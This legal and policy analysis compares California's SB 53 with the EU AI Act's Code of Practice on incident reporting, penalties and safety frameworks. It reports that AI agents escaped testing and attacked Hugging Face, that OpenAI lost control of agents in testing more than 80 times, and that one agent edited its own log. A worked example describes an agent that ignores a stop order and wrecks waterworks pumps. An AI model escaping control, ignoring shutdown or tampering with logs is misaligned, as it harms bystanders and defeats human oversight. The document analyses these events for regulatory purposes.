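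### Proposals to widen California's definition

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that the Governor had acted amid alarm over the summer's incidents. According to LawAI, Executive Order N-9-26 calls for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover events like the Hugging Face attack. The state's report followed on 18 November and recommends expanding incident reporting, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

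None of this is law yet. In *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, Wolffe (2026) reported on 1 December that Newsom planned another order to help agencies prepare for bills that legislators had drafted. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

LawAI proposes that developers report certain events, including theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack, even if no one is harmed. This would cover the contractor's theft, the agent that edited its log, and the 2026 break-ins. LawAI and GovAI also want developers to report near misses, and GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

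The objection to a wider duty is that it could overwhelm a small state office with minor reports. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". LawAI's list partly addresses this concern, because a company can more easily tell whether a model has attacked another system than whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

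### One procedure for both regimes

A company can handle incidents under both regimes with one team and one form, as long as it applies the two definitions separately.

1. *At once.* The person on duty records when the company first suspected that its model was involved. All deadlines run from this time, even if the company is not yet certain.
2. *Within 24 hours.* Safety and legal staff decide whether anyone is in imminent danger and, if so, tell the police or another suitable authority.
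3. *Within two days.* The team decides whether the event is a critical safety incident, a serious incident, both or neither, and writes down its reasons. It then sends the AI Office an initial report on any serious incident, with unknown facts marked as unknown.
4. *Within 15 days.* The team reports any critical safety incident to Cal OES. It can take most of the text from the European report, but must add why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.
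5. *Every four weeks.* The team updates the AI Office until the incident is resolved, and sends Cal OES an amended report if the facts have changed.
6. *Within 60 days of resolution.* The team sends the AI Office its final report with the root cause analysis. The company keeps the records for at least five years.

The two-day target is stricter than the Code requires for most incidents, but it saves the team from arguing about which European deadline applies while the facts are still unclear. It also fits within the 72-hour deadlines in some other states' laws. Early reports will contain more gaps and mistakes, which later updates can correct.

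Suppose the company learns at 10:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 that an agent has ignored an order to stop, destroyed the pumps at a French waterworks and injured three workers. The agent is still running. Because more people are at risk, the company must alert a suitable authority by 10:00 on Tuesday. Its initial report to the AI Office is due on Wednesday 3 March, because the damage to critical infrastructure is permanent. It must also report to Cal OES by 16 March, because SB 53's reporting duty is not limited to harm in California. If the company files its initial European report on 3 March, its first update to the AI Office is due by 31 March. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, its final European report is due by 19 June.

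## Enforcement, and the choice between one framework and two

Until 2026, a developer that broke a promise in its safety framework risked little beyond bad publicity. SB 53 made the largest developers' promises legal duties, with a penalty for breaking them. EU enforcement is less direct, because the Commission enforces the AI Act and not the framework itself. This difference affects how much a company should write down and whether it should use one document or two.

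### Penalties under SB 53

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a document that SB 53 requires, or produces one that does not comply;
- breaks the ban on false or misleading statements;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

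The penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The Legislature did not explain how to count violations. Suppose a company promises four safeguards for a model and releases it with none of them. This could be one violation, because there was one release, or four, because the company broke four promises. The Attorney General might also try to count each day the model stays on sale as a separate violation, but California statutes that impose daily penalties usually do so explicitly, and SB 53 has no such language.

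The ban on materially false or misleading statements exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement is not exempt. For example, a company's head of safety might tell journalists that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, when a bug in the test has inflated the figure. The exception probably applies if the company had checked the test properly. If an engineer had reported the bug a week earlier and the head of safety never read the report, the statement was sincere but perhaps not reasonable.

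The good-faith exception does not apply to the duty to follow the framework. If a company promises in its framework that outside experts will try to break every filter before release, and one filter is released untested because of a scheduling error, the company has violated its framework even if everyone there believed the test had taken place. Its good faith might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

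The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty section covers only large ones. A start-up with $200 million in revenue could knowingly lie about its model's risks and owe nothing under that section. The Attorney General would need another statute, most obviously California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). A breach of SB 53 could count as an unlawful practice, and a lie to customers could count as a fraudulent one.

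Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a breach. Anyone can compare a published framework with a system card, but insiders may be the only people who know that a company skipped a promised test. The committee reported that legislators had removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, so a contractor who ran the company's tests would have less protection than an employee who saw the same breach.

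### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach. It accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

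OpenAI calls this document the Preparedness Framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The framework required special safeguards meant to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

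OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

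If OpenAI's reading of the framework is right, the clarification was harmless. If the original text required the safeguards, a remark in a safety report probably could not change that. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons for the change, and OpenAI could argue that the safety report did roughly that. But this argument would be awkward for OpenAI, which says it only clarified the text, because it implies that the earlier version meant something else.

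The two sides also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, but it admitted it had no definitive test and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In a California court, the Attorney General would have to prove the breach, so the lack of a good test would probably help OpenAI. Under the Code, the lack of a good test would count against a signatory, which has to justify its own conclusion and allow a safety margin for weak tests.

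The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026, and no court had decided how to read an ambiguous framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework.

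### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face during testing. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

The suit nevertheless concerns the kind of conduct SB 53 regulates. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing robust monitoring and secure test environments when it had "failed to comply with its own internal policies". One of those policies was the continuous monitoring that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only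 days later, from Hugging Face.

If that account is correct, the same facts might also support a penalty under SB 53, even though Cal OES judged that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the attack also fell outside the enforcement rules. That is doubtful for the duty to follow a framework, because a developer can break a promise to monitor its models without causing a critical safety incident. Whether OpenAI broke such a promise depends on what it promised for models in testing.

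Bonta may have preferred the Unfair Competition Law because it offers more than a fine, which is all that SB 53's penalty section provides. He wants restitution, the surrender of profits, and court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices. The Unfair Competition Law also does not require him to show that the conduct involved catastrophic risk.

Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one violation for each customer who read a misleading statement, a million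 such customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant.

The investigation also showed how far California depends on what a company hands over. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) adds that the office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta now accuses the company of obstruction and says it supplied mostly public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. But SB 53 gives the state no right to examine a model, so in disputes like this one the state has to rely on its general investigative powers.

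Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies (SpaceX owns xAI). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not penalties. SB 53 reserves its own penalty for the Attorney General, but this may not prevent a private plaintiff from suing over a breach of a framework as an unlawful business practice. The plaintiff would at least have to show that it lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard when the harm is a risk to everyone.

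The nonprofits build much of their case on the companies' own warnings, including the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". A lawyer who reads this complaint may advise a company to publish fewer candid estimates. That would be a loss, because the Code asks signatories for this kind of candour about risk.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor frontier models, in training and testing, for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Scott Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted his original, broader bill.

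### What the Commission can do

Since August 2026, Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act have let the Commission demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or make the provider withdraw or recall it. Before the Commission requires such measures, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, where the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

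Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can impose a fine for breaching duties under the Act, giving incomplete or misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure. If OpenAI answered a formal request from the Commission in the way Bonta describes, that answer alone could lead to a fine.

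A promise in an EU Framework becomes enforceable through the Code and Article 55. A signatory commits under the Code to implement its Framework, and it relies on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. If it ignores the Framework, it can no longer rely on the Code in this way, and the Commission can examine whether it has breached Article 55. The signatory could still try to show that it met the legal duty by other means.

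Suppose a company promises in its framework to check the identity of every customer who wants advanced hacking functions. It later replaces the checks with a monitoring system that stops more attacks, but forgets to update the framework. In the EU, it must record that it departed from its Framework, but it has a good argument that it still manages the risk adequately. In California, it has still committed a violation by failing to comply with its framework, although the better safeguard might reduce the penalty.

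The Commission must take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine, so signatories may receive a smaller one. Meta, which did not sign, faces the same maximum fine without that possible reduction.

The Commission had not publicly fined any model provider under the Act by early December 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents broke out of test environments. Both companies have signed the Code, so these cases could show how much weight the Commission gives to a signatory's own Framework. The Commission would first have to reject the argument that the Act's research exemption covers the tests.

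### The maximum fines for one company

An invented company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion faces very different maximum fines under the two regimes.

| | SB 53, one violation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $600 million |
| Share of annual turnover | 0.005% | 3% |
| Time the company needs to take in that amount | 26 minutes | 11 days |

The €15 million alternative is irrelevant for this company, because 3% of its turnover is far more. To match that 3%, California would need to prove 600 violations, each severe enough for the maximum penalty.

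Suppose the company releases a model without the weapons filter it promised, states in its transparency report that it followed its framework, and later fails to report a critical safety incident. The Attorney General could claim three violations and seek up to $3 million in penalties. The Commission could fine the company up to $600 million if the missing filter put it in breach of Article 55.

Losing access to the market could cost more than the fine. If the company earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, it takes in about $96 million there each week. If it had to withdraw all its models, its lost revenue would match the maximum fine in a little over six weeks. SB 53 provides no power to order a withdrawal.

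The contrast is even greater for small companies. For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so its maximum fine in the EU is the fixed €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. In California, it would fall below the revenue threshold and face no penalty under SB 53.

These figures are maximums, and either authority would have to consider how serious the violation was. The California case may also be easier to prove. The Commission may have to show that a company's whole treatment of a risk was inadequate, while the Attorney General may need only a sentence in a public document and evidence that the company did not follow it. A company could well lose a small case in California long before a major Commission case is finished.

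### When European detail becomes a Californian promise

A company that publishes the text it wrote for the AI Office can end up with stricter duties in California than in the EU. Suppose its EU Framework contains this sentence:

> Our evaluation team spends 20 business days testing each new model for biological risk.

The company took its testing period from the Code, where the figure is only guidance. When a small model needs just 14 days of testing, the company explains why in its Model Report, and the AI Office accepts the explanation. But if the company's published California framework also commits it to the longer period, the shorter test breaks that public commitment, even though the AI Office accepted the explanation.

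The same problem can arise elsewhere in the Code, which often lets a signatory replace a standard method with one that works equally well. A company that copies the standard method into its framework as a fixed promise gives up that freedom in California.

One solution is to write the flexibility into the promise:

> Our evaluation team ordinarily spends 20 business days testing each new model for biological risk. The head of evaluation may approve a shorter period and must record the reasons.

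The 14-day test now complies if the head of evaluation approved it and wrote down why. The company would still break its promise if it cut the test short without approval. But if it added "as appropriate" to every commitment, the AI Office could no longer tell what the company planned to do, and the document might fail the Code's requirement to describe its measures and justify its criteria.

Details such as the number of testing days are usually better placed in the confidential Model Report than in the framework. The tiers, their safeguards and the criteria for accepting risk, however, have to stay in the EU Framework, and they are also the promises that matter most in California.

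A confidential annex is riskier, because if the public text says that the company "follows the procedures in Annex B", the Attorney General could argue that the annex is part of the framework and that the company has failed to publish it. The company may redact trade secrets or security details, but not a passage just because it creates a risk of penalties.

### The arguments for one document and for two

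The best argument for a single framework is consistency. Suppose a company sets its second cyber tier at 40 hours in the EU Framework and at 60 hours in the California framework, and its new model can complete tasks that take an expert 50 hours. The company would have to tell the AI Office that the model had reached the tier and add safeguards, while the public in California would read that the model was below the threshold. Each statement might be accurate under its own definition, but a reader who later saw both would have good reason to feel misled, and the Attorney General might also find them misleading.

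A single document also takes less work. The company needs only one review, one explanation of each change and one set of instructions for its engineers. Engineers are also more likely to follow one text than to remember which of two applies to a particular model.

The objection to a single text is that it exposes the company to more penalties, because it puts the Code's longer list of risks and more detailed commitments into a document that California can enforce line by line. A cautious legal department might then make the whole text vaguer, and the AI Office would get a worse framework than one written for it alone. Careful wording reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because the tiers and safeguards have to be specific.

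Companies that prefer two documents can divide them in two ways. One is to write a detailed framework for the AI Office and a shorter one for California. This limits the company's exposure, because the published text needs to cover only California's ten topics and catastrophic risks. But the two documents could contradict each other, as in the example of the two cyber tiers. The company can avoid this by using the same tiers and safeguards in both and omitting only supporting detail from the public version, but then much of the exposure remains.

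The other option is to write one compliance framework for every regulator and keep a separate voluntary policy for aims the company might not achieve. For example, the voluntary policy could say that the company hopes to protect its model weights against the most capable governments by 2028. If the company made that a firm commitment in its California framework and missed the date, it could owe a penalty, so without a voluntary policy it might not announce the goal at all.

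A company can also change a voluntary policy more freely. This advantage is small in California, where a company can weaken even its binding framework if it publishes its reasons, but larger under the stricter Code.

The main objection to a separate voluntary policy is that a company may move its most important promises there and leave little in the binding text. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the law would keep developers from quietly abandoning their commitments, but that holds only for commitments in the framework the law covers.

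A company can still be liable for statements in a policy it calls voluntary. If the policy says that an independent committee reviews every release, and no such committee exists, the statement falls under SB 53's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes it. Bonta's suit against OpenAI likewise relies on public assurances as well as internal policies. A sincere aim that the company later abandons is different, because it was not false when the company stated it.

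For a company under both regimes, one compliance framework with a clearly labelled voluntary policy seems better than separate frameworks for Europe and California. Readers can understand that a company has duties and also hopes to do more, but they will find it much harder to understand why the same model is above a danger threshold in the European framework and below it in the Californian one. The arrangement works only if the compliance framework contains the tiers, safeguards and release criteria that the company actually uses.

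### What the companies have done

Anthropic has adopted this arrangement. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and said it would use the document to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains voluntary and sets out what Anthropic thinks good practice should be, even where this differs from the law.

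Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy cover different sets of risks. When the compliance framework launched, it did not list harmful manipulation among the risks it covered. The version of Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* dated 23 July 2026 does list it, so Anthropic appears to have added it after the launch. The thresholds in the voluntary policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development.

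Manipulation was the only one of the Code's four specified risks missing from the original list. SB 53 does not cover manipulation, so Anthropic most likely added it because the company also uses the framework for the EU, although the phrase "other regulatory requirements" does not name the Code.

The Legislature did not say whether California could penalise Anthropic for breaking a commitment on manipulation in its published framework. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing *catastrophic* risks, so Anthropic could argue that the passages on manipulation are not legally part of it. The Attorney General could reply that Anthropic published a single document as its framework and must comply with all of it. Anthropic's argument fits the definition better, and a company can strengthen it by stating in the document which sections it wrote only for the EU.

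Anthropic's voluntary policy still has some force inside the company. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and the board receives the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These arrangements can reveal a breach, but they do not let the state collect a penalty for it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began as a voluntary policy and became the subject of the first complaint under SB 53. In Nolan's account, OpenAI disputed the Midas Project's reading of the framework, but not that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow it. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI made a stronger commitment, such as human monitoring of every cyber test, the state could enforce that too.

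Other large developers had also published policies before SB 53 took effect. Google DeepMind has its Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft its Frontier Governance Framework, Meta its Frontier AI Framework and xAI its Risk Management Framework. SB 53 does not prescribe a title or require a new document, so a large frontier developer can adapt an existing policy if it covers the ten topics. The developer must then comply with that policy. Google, Microsoft and xAI have committed to the Code's safety chapter, so they also need an EU Framework for each model with systemic risk that they place on the European market. Meta has not, so it has less reason to combine both sets of required contents in one document, though it could still use its California framework as part of its evidence to EU regulators.

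### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, tested how much such documents commit companies to do. They scored each of 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement with each score.

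Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, which the study calls the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
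| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though companies can copy governance arrangements from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Even the peer ceiling is low in risk analysis, which suggests that part of the problem there is a lack of established methods.

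The scores are a poor measure of how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and checked for the presence of commitments more than their quality. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also chose a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Campos and Papadatos, who argued for prescribed standards in their own work, co-wrote the study, but readers can check the published reasons for each score. The companies have had to adapt their documents to two new sets of rules since the study.

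A low score does not mean that a framework violates SB 53 either. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Such wording may be enough in California, but it would be a more serious weakness under the Code, which calls for measurable risk tiers. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, which signatories must now do as part of the Code's open search.

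The study's findings on language matter most for enforcement. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". They often promised to develop safeguards later instead of naming them. If a company writes that it may consider a pause and then continues without one, the Attorney General has almost no basis for claiming that it broke its commitment. Anyone who knows the test results can check whether a company kept a commitment to pause when a model reaches a stated tier without the required safeguards.

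SB 53's penalty thus gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which score badly in public ratings. Those ratings encourage more specific frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues list several besides their own, including the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch. For signatories, the AI Office can go further and reject a vague framework as inadequate. A company bound only by SB 53 can keep its vague wording if it is willing to accept the criticism.

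Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Both regimes now require companies to give reasons for changes, but only California requires them to publish those reasons.

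## Whether compliance with one regime can count toward the other

Neither SB 53 nor the Code treats compliance with the other as compliance with itself, so a company that has satisfied the AI Office still has to satisfy California, and vice versa. However, the company may be able to use the same evidence and outside standards for both.

### Reuse, shared standards and recognition

A company *reuses* a document when it gives the same text or test results to two authorities and each judges them by its own rules. A *shared standard* is a separate text, such as an international standard for protecting model weights, that a company can use under both regimes. *Legal recognition* goes further by requiring an authority to treat compliance with another jurisdiction's law as compliance with its own.

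The distinction matters when the authorities disagree. Suppose a company publishes its EU Framework as its California framework but forgets to explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". SB 53 requires that explanation in the framework, but the Code does not. The AI Office accepts the document, but the Attorney General sues. The AI Office's approval is no defence, because the company has only reused a document. Following an international standard would have helped only if it had led the company to include the explanation. If California legally recognised compliance with the Code, the Attorney General would have no case.

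### What SB 53 accepts from elsewhere

Section 5(c) of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, makes its duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". The Legislature did not limit "other law" to American law, so the phrase most naturally includes the AI Act. A developer therefore cannot argue that a stricter European duty replaces a Californian one on the same subject.

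SB 53 comes closest to recognizing compliance with another regime in its rules on incidents. Cal OES may by regulation designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to those rules. The federal text must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, but it need not require any report to California. A developer that tells Cal OES it will follow the designated text then complies with California's incident rules to the extent that it follows that text.

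Choosing to follow a designated federal rule carries a risk, because failing to meet that rule is itself a violation of SB 53. If Cal OES designates a federal rule with a ten-day deadline, a company that has chosen to follow it and reports an incident on day 12 has violated SB 53, even though California's ordinary deadline is 15 days.

The clause covers only federal texts. Cal OES could therefore designate voluntary federal guidance but not Article 55 of the EU AI Act, even though Article 55 is binding and carries large fines. Even if the Legislature extended the clause to foreign law, the Code might not fully qualify, because California requires companies to report some deception by models even when it harms nobody, and the Code does not.

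The one indirect route is for a federal agency to adopt the Code's incident rules as guidance, which Cal OES could then consider designating. This is unlikely under an administration that has made deregulation the centre of its AI policy.

SB 53 has no similar clause for frameworks or transparency reports. It does let a developer publish the contents of a transparency report inside a larger document, so a signatory could add the information California requires to the public summary of its Model Report and post a single file. That file would satisfy SB 53 because it contained all the required information, regardless of the AI Office's assessment.

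The framework required by SB 53 must describe how the developer incorporates international standards. A signatory to the Code can also cite the Code there, but this covers only one of the ten topics that the framework must address.

Thresholds set outside California may also affect who falls under SB 53. The Department of Technology must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law when it makes its yearly recommendations on the law's definitions. A federal threshold could largely determine a recommendation, because the Department must align with a federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. It has no such duty towards a European definition, though the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations might still inform a recommendation.

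### What the Code accepts from elsewhere

Under Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory may refer in its Model Report to information it has already given the AI Office, but not to information it has given only to other authorities. If a company has sent a summary of risks from internal use only to Cal OES, it cannot simply cite that summary in a later Model Report. But SB 53 does not forbid the company to share its own summary, so it can send the AI Office a copy and then refer to it.

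The Code is more open to international standards. According to one of its recitals, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover its provisions. Suppose an international body publishes a standard on protecting model weights that covers outside attackers thoroughly but not insiders. A signatory could use it for outside attackers but would still need the Code's controls against insiders. In California, the same standard would help with two framework topics, incorporating standards and protecting unreleased weights. The company would still have to add its practices against insiders, because SB 53 covers transfers by "internal or external parties".

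An international standard also carries less legal weight in the EU than a harmonised European standard, which gives a presumption of conformity. A company that follows an international standard may have to persuade the AI Office that the standard is good enough. If a European standards body later adopted the same text as a harmonised standard, the company would gain the presumption.

A safety method that a company developed for California can count in Europe on its merits. The Code's recitals favour alternative methods that are at least as safe and more efficient. Compliance with SB 53 would not be enough by itself, because the AI Office would have to look at what the company does.

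The two texts differ in how far they accommodate foreign secrecy laws. The Code lets a signatory redact its Model Report where national security laws that apply to the signatory require it, and does not limit this exception to European laws. The exception could matter for American companies. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US federal government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. If a similar directive covered a model's technical details, an American signatory might have to withhold them from the AI Office.

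SB 53 allows redactions necessary to comply with "any federal or state law", but does not mention foreign law. A company that had to remove a researcher's personal data under European privacy law would need to rely on another ground, such as public safety, or write the document without the data.

### Two readings of how close the regimes are

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including SB 53, the Code and a proposal by Anthropic. It concluded that they share the same basic measures for governing frontier models, namely a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count and how severe the harm must be.

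The texts support CSIS's view that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than California does. There are narrow exceptions, such as autonomous extortion, minor injuries after a loss of control, and models that a company uses only in California.

The two regimes overlap more in the topics they cover than in the duties they impose, so they converge less than they appear to. Only SB 53 always requires a large developer to publish its framework, and only the Code requires a company to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. Independent testing is also a governance question, and CSIS itself found no clear agreement on it. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to add a duty to retain an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final version.

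Fine takes nearly the opposite view in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Fine argues that the two laws have little in common beyond being governance frameworks. The starkest contrast in the article is scope. The AI Act covers companies that use or develop AI systems, while SB 53 applies only to developers of the largest models.

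That is true of the AI Act as a whole, but much of the article compares SB 53 with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as the conformity assessment required before sale. A frontier developer does not need this assessment merely because its model carries systemic risk. The choice of comparison also affects the penalties, since Fine gives the maximum for misleading a regulator as €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, but the limit for a provider of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3%. The article is right that the EU defines reportable incidents much more broadly than SB 53 does, because the EU definition applies to frontier models as well.

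CSIS is the better guide for a company deciding which documents to reuse, because the two frameworks share headings and much of the same text can go into both. On whether European approval protects a company in California, Fine's emphasis on the differences is closer to the law. Their practical advice is much the same, because Fine also recommends a single governance programme that takes account of both laws.

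### Enacted laws and proposals

Several measures could change how much of one company's work serves both regimes. Some are already law, while others are only proposals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; a state office that can make rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Annual independent audits |
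| California's SB 813 | Enacted | A voluntary scheme for independent verifiers |
| California's AB 1405 | Enacted | A state registry of AI auditors and standards for their work |
| California's November 2026 report | Recommendations | Mandatory standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | A uniform national standard |

### New York and Illinois

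Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the law's required frameworks, transparency reports and definition of catastrophic risk as identical to California's. But METR considers New York's framework requirements more detailed, so a company should check the framework it wrote for California against the New York statute before using it there.

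The clearest difference is the speed of reporting. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that developers must report a critical safety incident to New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. Suppose an attack using stolen model weights injures someone, all three regimes require a report, and every deadline runs from 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. The company would have to report by 9:00 on Thursday 4 March in New York, by 6 March in the EU and by 16 March in California. A company that meets New York's deadline could send the same facts to the AI Office early, but it would still have to apply the EU's wider definition of an incident.

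New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement about its identity and ownership, and to pay a share of the cost of administering these filings. The new office within the Department of Financial Services can make rules, so New York's requirements could move closer to or further from the Code without a new statute. Cal OES, by contrast, has no general power to prescribe what a framework must contain.

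Illinois goes further than California on outside checks, which brings it closer to the Code. Developers must retain an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But this audit differs from the Code's external evaluation, in which the evaluator has to test the model itself. If a company promises to ask each model 100 questions about weapons, an auditor can confirm that it asked all 100 without judging whether the questions were any good.

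An Illinois audit could still be useful in Europe. Under the Code, a signatory's internal auditors should have support from "external assurance as appropriate", and an annual audit of whether the company follows its own framework could provide some of that assurance. The AI Office would decide for itself how much the audit proved.

New York and Illinois have clauses like California's on federal rules. New York's office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. In Illinois, a developer can rely on a designated federal standard but violates state law if it fails to meet that standard. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* points out that the Illinois Attorney General might therefore enforce federal requirements that the federal government chooses not to enforce. Neither firm describes a similar route for European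 rules.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national compliance standard. A shared standard makes compliance easier within the United States, but it could make later alignment with Europe harder. If California alone expanded its definition of catastrophic risk to include manipulation, its law would move closer to the Code but further from New York's law.

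### Verifiers, auditors and mandatory testing

Two new California laws set up outside checks on AI companies but do not require companies to use them. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported on 10 September that Governor Newsom had signed both. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems and models. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the scheme as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, described the bill as setting minimum standards for audits under other state statutes. SB 53 does not require an audit, so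 for now it does not guarantee these auditors any work.

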